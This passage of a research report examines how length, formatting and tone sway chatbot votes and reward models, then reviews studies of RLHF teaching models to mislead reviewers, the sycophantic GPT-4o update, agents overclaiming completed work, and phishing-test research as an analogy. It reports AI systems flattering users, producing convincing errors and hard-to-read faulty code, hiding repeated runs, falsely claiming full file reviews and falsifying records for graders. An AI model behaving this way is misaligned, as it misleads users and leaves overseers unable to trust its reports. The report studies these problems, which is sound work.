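Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap comes to 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Standardising each ratio, by dividing it by its standard deviation across all the votes, then puts the four features on the same scale.

The regression can separate style from strength because each chatbot's answers vary in length and formatting. If a chatbot wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. When two answers match in all four features, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the plain one. The new scores therefore estimate how often each chatbot would win if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponent's.

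### What one unit is worth

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone.

| Feature | August 2024, formatting only | August 2024, with length | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| List items | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
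| Emojis | – | – | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.0034 |

To turn a coefficient into a win probability, we need to know the feature's unit. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Arena's method for a smaller vote, explains that each of Arena's 2024 coefficients multiplies a standardised difference, so one unit is one standard deviation. The April 2025 regression built on the same method. If two chatbots are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer should win with probability σ(0.2381), or about 56%, equivalent to about 41 points on the leaderboard. The same advantage in headers gives σ(0.0290), or 50.7%. An answer one standard deviation ahead in length, headers, lists and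 bold text would win about 57% of the time.

These effects are smaller than raw results suggest. Huang and colleagues had people compare answers from chatbots trained by AI agents, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Much of that was because stronger chatbots also wrote longer answers. In a regression that controlled for which chatbot wrote each answer and how it was formatted, one standard deviation of length raised the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to only about 54%, and the margin of error included no effect.

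The effect of each feature is much less certain than their combined effect. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard for the regression to separate the effects of length and formatting. The August 2024 coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also included length. In the first round of votes run by Huang and colleagues, lists and bold text mattered more than length, but in the second round length mattered most and bold text not at all. Arena's small coefficients for formatting are therefore weak evidence that formatting hardly matters.

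### Tone and waiting time

LMArena does not give the unit for tone, so those coefficients do not convert into probabilities in the same way. In the raw results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

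A chatbot that cannot do what a user asked will probably sound more negative than one that can, so voters may be penalizing the failure rather than the tone. But the general preference for enthusiasm is awkward for anyone who relies on approval to judge technical work, where a neutral tone is normal.

The evidence on emojis is mixed. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters and AI judges strongly favour emojis, lists, links and bold text. However, the Arena coefficient for emojis is close to zero.

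Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard, for which users of the company's chat platform occasionally compare two answers during a conversation. Users preferred answers that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work. The preference could be partly justified, because a model that spends more time on a question may also give a better answer. But if the wait itself makes users prefer an answer, a model could gain votes by delaying its output.

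### Which chatbots rose and fell

Style control changed some chatbots' rankings considerably in August 2024. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first. When LMArena added tone and emojis to the style controls in April 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

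The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute because it differed from the version Meta had released for download. LMArena, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review, added the released version to the site and promised to change its rules.

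Comparing two leaderboards suggests that the customisation won many votes. In data released in July 2025 and analysed in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the experimental Maverick had a plain score of 1067, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061. Two months later, Scale AI ranked 13 models. Before any style control, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for fifth place and the public Maverick came last. The two sites have different users and questions, and the two versions of Maverick may also have differed in substance, so it is uncertain how much the customisation helped.

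Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies may still test several private variants, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests. They can therefore release whichever variant voters like best. This gives presentation another way to influence the final product, even if nobody intends to mislead.

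Style control has been the default view of the main leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. In August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to showing plain scores by default because style seemed to affect search answers differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases. Voters in some contests favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation.

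### Answers with planted errors

Arena votes don't record which answers were wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) planted errors to find out how judges weigh them against length and language. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers contained factual errors, and one with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Some imitated a learner of English, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100.

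The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with advanced degrees from English-speaking countries, and two AI models. They compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji calculated ratings on a scale where a 400-point difference again means odds of 10 to 1.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
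| Correct facts, poor grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are short or ungrammatical. Crowd workers did so even when the errors were major. Based on their ratings, an answer with three major errors would beat a correct but short one about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical ones but not above short ones. Experts, however, rated answers with major errors well below both. They rated answers with several minor errors about level with short ones.

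Sensitivity to errors is better measured by how often judges preferred a correct answer to one of the same length with major errors. The ratings imply that crowd workers did so 59% of the time, experts 83% and GPT-4 97%. Crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but the delay evidently did not make them check facts carefully. The expert figure is imprecise because the experts judged only 200 pairs. The experts specialised in English rather than in the subjects of the questions, although Wu and Aji had chosen questions that needed no specialist knowledge.

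Wu and Aji also asked crowd workers and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This significantly improved GPT-4's evaluations, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of the crowd workers. GPT-4 had sometimes identified the major errors in a long answer and still rated it above a short, correct one. A separate accuracy score stops length from outweighing an error that a judge has already found, but it cannot help a judge who has not noticed the error, which may explain the crowd workers' results.

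A form with a separate field for accuracy may therefore help reviewers of AI output, but only if they also have the time and knowledge to find mistakes. Readers of Atlassian's polished proposal might have needed such a form, or more time and knowledge.

### Bias or better answers

Style coefficients are hard to interpret mainly because nobody randomly assigned the length or layout of the chatbots' answers. LMSYS acknowledges that its data are observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, style control would take away credit that the chatbot deserved.

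In the vote run by Huang and colleagues, one chatbot came last, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. After the AI agent that was training this chatbot received the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the chatbot's deficit against a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. Both deficits were calculated with style held equal, which should have removed any advantage from length alone. The longer answers were therefore probably more complete, although a formula with a single weight for length may correct too little for such an extreme difference.

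Length also seems to matter most when answers are short. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot leaderboard run by the French government. Among short answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among long ones. We would expect this pattern if voters reward completeness much more than padding.

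The link between bold text and winning is harder to explain by the completeness of the answers. In the French data, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, even after the regression accounted for length, vocabulary and other formatting. In an even contest, that is a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Bold text can still help readers find the main point of a good answer, and better chatbots may use it more sensibly.

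If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests and found that agreement was slightly lower on all seven with formatting held equal, though each difference could be due to chance. On the broadest test, which covered 38 chatbots, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The choice of ranking matters a great deal to individual companies. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

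Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of otherwise identical answers. The student experiment on highlighted evidence did something similar on a small scale. Without such an experiment on votes, the coefficients are best read as upper estimates of how much the style features they cover sway voters on their own. The true effect could still be larger, because some unmeasured difference between the answers could be hiding part of it.

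### How voting differs from reviewing

Voting for a preferred answer is a different task from reviewing one for errors. Arena's leaderboards rank models by how often people prefer them, according to its help pages (Arena, 2026). Voters can reasonably prefer an answer because it is friendly or easy to follow. Many ask a question because they don't know the answer, and voters face no consequences for choosing a wrong one.

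The votes also cannot show what share of errors people miss, or separate leniency from the ability to spot errors. Voters choose between two answers, so a general readiness to accept whatever a chatbot writes would not show up in the result. That leniency matters a great deal when a reviewer, as is usual, sees only one output and decides whether it is good enough.

If length affected reviewers as much as it affects Arena voters, a reviewer who accepted 40% of wrong outputs would accept about 46% once those outputs were one standard deviation longer. That would be a modest gain for a misaligned model on any single output, but it would add up over thousands. The real effect could be smaller, because looking for errors is a reviewer's job, or larger, because long outputs take more time to check.

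In the French data, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The difference for length was smaller and could have been due to chance. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of a chatbot's work. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who stop, or have different questions.

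Votes influence AI models more directly when companies use them as training data for RLHF. Zhang and colleagues found that making less than 1% of the data biased was enough to give a significant formatting bias to a reward model, which predicts human ratings for use in training. They also found that training methods easily exploit such a bias, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

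## Training a model on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train a model on Arena's votes or on ratings that companies collect elsewhere. Raters sometimes mistake convincing errors for good answers, so RLHF may unintentionally teach the model to produce such errors.

### How RLHF works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models. It then writes its own answers to many prompts. The company uses reward signals to rate these answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

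Asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, usually choices between two answers to the same question, and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and usually uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's leaderboard, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two chatbots.

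Training then raises the average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result that ideal training would reach:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r) / Z

Here β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. If β is 2 and one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies the odds of getting the first rather than the second by e², or about 7.4. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows how a small flaw in the scores can have a large effect.

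### Being right and looking right

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a fifth of its answers look convincing, whether right or wrong. The table shows what happens under two reward models when β is 2. The first cannot check answers and gives a point to any that look convincing. The second also gives a point to any that are right.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward model cannot check answers | Reward model can check answers |
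|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| Right but unconvincing | 40% | 18% | 31% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 32% | 8% |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 40% | 18% | 4% |

If the reward model cannot check answers, training leaves accuracy at 50% but raises the share of wrong answers that look convincing from 20% to 65%. A reviewer who accepts whatever looks convincing will then miss more than three times as many errors. If the reward model can check answers, accuracy rises to 88%, so there are far fewer wrong answers. The share of them that look convincing still rises to 65%, because training removes unconvincing errors faster than convincing ones.

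The miss rate can rise even when training has greatly improved a model, so a study of RLHF has to report accuracy as well. It also matters a great deal whether the reward model had the information needed to identify correct answers.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training makes a type of answer more common exactly when the average of e^(β × r) is higher for that type than for all other answers. In the example, this average is 7.4 for convincing errors under both reward models. For all other answers, it is 1.7 when the reward model cannot check them, so convincing errors become more common, and 9.8 when it can, so convincing errors become rarer. When β is small, comparing the average scores is enough. When β is large, a few answers with very high scores can determine the result.

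### What reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. In roughly 30% to 40% of cases, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than the corrections.

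They then had a model answer each question normally several times and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward model favoured it and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. Reward models can therefore also encourage honest corrections, and in this test they did so more often than not.

Agreeing with a false belief is a matter of content, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing presentation. The study used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or more full of jargon, while keeping other features as similar as possible. Four reward models scored both versions. For each feature, 100 pairs were also judged by three people each.

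Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for lists, at around 15%, because people liked lists too.

The data used to train the reward models may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such small differences. Their choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the five features in the rewritten answers, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Some of the gap may come from a difference between the two groups of people's tasks, since the people who supplied the training data judged ordinary answers that differed in many ways at once.

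Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by giving the reward models extra examples in which the exaggerated answer was rejected. But correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

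Shorter answers may simply have had less room for doubts and reasoning, and the experiment used only one small model. But a developer who measured only length would have counted the penalty as a success. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out such a shift. This matters for reviewers because, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people trust answers more when the wording is confident.

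### An experiment with reviewers short of time

A model can exploit a reward model without misleading people, who may see at once that its answers are bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real reviewers were misled, using about 150 hours of human work.

The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models are small and now old.

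The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other from Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the reviewers, who had typically written two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

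For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had 3 minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' overall error rate | Miss rate |
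|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the reward model trained on Arena votes. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it answered correctly do not affect them.

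With the Arena reward, reviewers must have become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more lenient. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points and errors of judgment by 7.4, while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8. These changes are only possible if the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were right and approved rose by just 0.1. General leniency would have raised approval of right answers too. The same calculation gives a similar result for programming if correctness did not change. With the other reading reward, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

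The reviewers put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both times, but reading a 5,000-token passage at a normal pace takes about 15 minutes, so they could only search it for support. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried checking than about careful review.

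### How the trained models won approval

Most of the tactics Wen and colleagues noticed involve content. In the reading task, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, gave consistent arguments for false conclusions and made subtle errors about cause and effect. The original model also invented evidence, but reviewers more often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. In the programming task, the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed reviewers' own tests, and it made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first.

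One of the trained model's tactics was to write faulty programs that were harder to read, with a more tangled structure and fewer separate, named parts. This is mainly a matter of presentation, since a programmer can usually tidy such code without changing what it does. Reviewers who could not follow a program's logic relied more on their tests, which the program often passed.

The experiment did not compare clear and tangled versions of the same program, so it cannot show how much of the higher miss rate came from readability. The evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch is therefore stronger than the evidence that presentation was the cause.

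### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training explain much of the result. They found that the code for the reading task gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story during RLHF. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story.

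This resembles the example in which the reward model cannot check answers. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward only how an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others.

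The researchers then repeated the training with the Arena-style reward model, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and asked the model to reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70%, and the reward rose with it.

Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also ran a version that kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story mattered for learning to answer correctly. But reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions, as they had in the original setup. The missing text alone therefore does not explain why accuracy had fallen there. The test also would not detect a model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed the same.

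Chandna and colleagues found possible problems with the programming task. Around a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, and a limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged denser code. That would be another explanation for why the programs were harder to read, but nobody has tested it. The researchers did not rerun the programming task, repeat the human study or test the other reading reward.

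Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they deliberately made the reward models flawed to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They did not tell the model to deceive people or reward it for doing so, so they consider the effect on people unintended. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, though they accept that leading laboratories may be able to avoid this. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these limits and describes its training as standard.

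Both sides have a point, because a rater short of time might well reward an argument without checking it, while a developer would normally give the model being trained the text it has to answer questions about. Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary RLHF creates as strong an incentive to mislead people as the paper suggests, but they do not dispute that training on approval can create one.

Reviewers did accept more errors from the trained models, which shows what can happen when the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But this result is poor evidence of how often that happens in practice. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

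### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Some evidence comes from a deployed model rather than an artificial training setup. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

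The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier company post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The same post says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

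The checks before release failed partly because one of them measured user approval, which had helped to cause the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the positive test and trial results and released the update.

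The episode shows that training on approval can change a widely used model in ways its developer did not intend. It does not show that users missed more factual errors, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. Flattery also involves both tone and content, since telling people that a bad plan is good is a false claim.

User feedback may also be riskier than ratings from paid workers. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people who judge answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share any mistake in the prompt. If this is right, an organisation should avoid training a model on approvals from the employees who requested the work.

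### Reports that overstate the work

More recent evidence comes from AI agents that report on long tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, which neither model had seen.

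Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help. Their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. If a useless method's results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

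Although the new methods did little, the write-ups also described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups left out facts that a reader needed, though they were not directly untrue. These are mostly faults of content, and plainer language would not have revealed the missing runs, which the researchers found by going through the agents' work.

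Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured misleading reports on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's payment software or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. They compared each report with a record of which files the model had opened. A file counted as opened if the model had seen even one line found only in that file. They had also planted one to four defects in each collection.

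| What happened | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Agent skipped files but claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

Agents that had skipped files hid or denied this 80% of the time. Even if every agent that opened all the files reported doing so, more than half of all claims of a full review were false, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from such a claim.

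The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but their readers knew to check further. The comparison between rows is rough because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

Training could explain this behaviour in two ways. If the people or models that grade an agent's work see only its final report, a false claim of completeness may earn a higher score than an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents nearly always finished them, so there were few cases in which a claim to have finished would have been false. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

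OpenAI reported that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions. It blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet when they skipped files, their reports were misleading 94% of the time. The new training may have worked on impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are possible but long and tedious.

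### Training or intent

This evidence does not establish that a model misled people to pursue an aim of its own. RLHF makes whatever scored well more common, so a model can learn to produce convincing errors without representing anyone's beliefs or wanting to change them. Deliberate deception requires that the model produce a misleading output because it will mislead someone.

The Epoch AI experiment comes closer to showing this than the work on RLHF does. The agents' records show that both models recognised that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores but repeated them anyway. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating rather than confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model could also know that a score is inflated without planning to hide this from a reader. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by using the record of what the agent did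 to define a false claim, regardless of the agent's reason.

They also cite an incident in which agents that expected a grader to inspect their records falsified some of them. That looks more deliberate, though the agents were apparently trying to get a higher score rather than pursue a hidden goal. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a model could mislead people when told to.

Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. The method had previously identified faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on errors from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model. The two models differed in other ways, so intent may not explain the gap, but a detector that works on planted misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that nobody intended.

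The cause of the errors also affects where reviewers should look. Errors that come from training should be most common where graders could not check the work, such as in long documents or tasks graded only on a final report, while a model with its own aims could place its errors elsewhere. Developers can reduce the errors that come from training by giving graders the source text and a record of the agent's actions.

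## What phishing research shows about cues and training

Phishing is fraud by message, usually email, in which the sender poses as someone the reader trusts and asks for a click, a password or a download. The sender shapes the message so that a busy reader will accept it, much as a misaligned model might shape a report. Phishing is certainly intended to deceive, whereas experiments have not established that any AI model misleads reviewers to pursue an aim of its own. Many organisations test their staff with harmless imitation phishing messages, so researchers have records of how tens of thousands of people respond during ordinary work.

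Reading phishing emails is an imperfect parallel to reviewing AI output. A phishing email comes from an unknown sender and the reader can ignore it, whereas a reviewer knows that a model wrote the output and has to decide whether to accept it. People also don't usually read email in order to check it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed phishing tests at a US university. In the campaigns that tracked opens, staff opened only about 35% of the test emails. Most people who did not click had probably never looked at the message, so their not clicking was not a sign of vigilance.

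Clicking on a phishing email does not show that the person judged it genuine. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) recorded 6,680 clicks on test emails at a large company. In more than a quarter of these cases, the person stopped there and did not, for example, enter a password on the page that opened. Click rates also leave out genuine emails that people mistake for phishing, so a low rate could reflect general caution rather than an ability to recognise fakes.

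### Rating how hard a message is to spot

Steves, Greene and Theofanos, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued in *A Phish Scale* that click rates should vary, because some phishing messages are harder to detect than others. Security managers often expect the rates to fall as training continues, and worry when they don't. Their scale rates a message's difficulty before anyone receives it. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) give the full rules in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*.

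A rater begins by counting cues, the features of an email that might reveal it as phishing. Emails with fewer cues are harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including misspellings, link text that hides the true address, missing logos, threats, and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts separately, so five misspellings are five cues. An email with 1 to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many".

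The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the reader's work, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points:

fit = workplace process + relevance to the job + current events + worry about not clicking − training

The formula adds points if the email imitates a real workplace process, concerns the reader's duties, matches something happening at the time, or makes the reader worry about ignoring it. It subtracts points if the readers have had training or warnings about such emails. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two ratings together give the difficulty.

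| Cues | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose a museum tests its staff in December with an email that seems to come from the building office. The email says that next year's parking permits are ready and asks staff to confirm their number plates through a link by Friday. A rater might count seven cues, which qualifies as "few": a sender name that hides the real address, link text that hides the destination, no logo, a greeting without a name, a deadline, no signature, and the imitation of a work process.

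For fit, the rater might give 6 points because the museum does announce permits by email, 4 because about half the staff drive to work, 8 because the old permits are about to expire, and 4 because staff don't want to lose their parking spaces. Subtracting 2 for a short course on phishing leaves 20, a strong fit, so the email is very difficult to detect. If the museum sent it in June to a team that works from home, the score might be 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the same email would be only moderately difficult to detect.

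How well a phishing email fits the recipient's work affects whether they are fooled more than the number of cues does, because fit affects which cues they notice. Steves and colleagues describe earlier research in which people whose work matched an email's story tended to overlook its suspicious details. For example, an employee who pays invoices all day may see nothing unusual in an email about an unpaid invoice, while a colleague who never handles invoices starts looking for something wrong.

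The cue count includes lures as well as mistakes. A deadline, for example, may make one reader suspicious and hurry another into clicking, but it always counts on the scale as making the email easier to detect. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that a cue's effect varies between people and suggest that later versions of the scale might weight the cues.

Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* by sending one email to each of 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Employees clicked on 7% of the emails rated easy and 15% of those rated hard, so the scale predicts behaviour to some extent. But the hard emails had both fewer cues and a stronger fit than the easy ones, so the result does not show which of the two accounts for the difference in clicks.

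### Grading planted errors in the same way

A test of reviewers could use the same two ratings. The cues would be visible signs of an error, such as totals that do not add up, missing units, or a sentence that contradicts a table. Fit would be how well the false claim matches what the reviewer expects. The report that gives a leak rate of 4% when 36 of 400 valves leak has one clear cue, the counts. If earlier batches leaked at about 4%, the claim fits well and few reviewers may do the division. If the report had given 90% instead, the cue would be just as visible, but the surprising figure would probably prompt a check.

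AI output will often have a strong fit, because it answers a request that the reader or a colleague made. In the Phish Scale's table, no email with a strong fit falls into the easiest-to-detect category, however many cues it has. The NIST cut-offs would not apply to AI output, so an organisation would have to set its own by planting errors and seeing which ones reviewers miss.

Grading errors by difficulty matters because a change in the mix of errors can look like a change in how well reviewers perform. Suppose reviewers always miss 20% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, and a company tests them twice with 100 planted errors.

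| Test | Easy errors missed | Hard errors missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (25 easy, 75 hard) | 5 | 45 | 50% |
| June (75 easy, 25 hard) | 15 | 15 | 30% |

A company that trained its reviewers in March might credit the training for a 20-point fall in the miss rate, even though the reviewers had not improved. Reporting the miss rate separately for each grade of difficulty would prevent this mistake. The rate for hard errors matters most with a misaligned model, which could choose errors that are hard to catch.

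The people who grade the errors should not also take the test. At Rozema and Davis's company, two security staff rated each email independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. To measure false alarms, a test would also need correct outputs that fit the reviewers' expectations as well as the errors do.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The best evidence on training comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. It analysed eight months of tests in 2023 on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the trial used ten different emails. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

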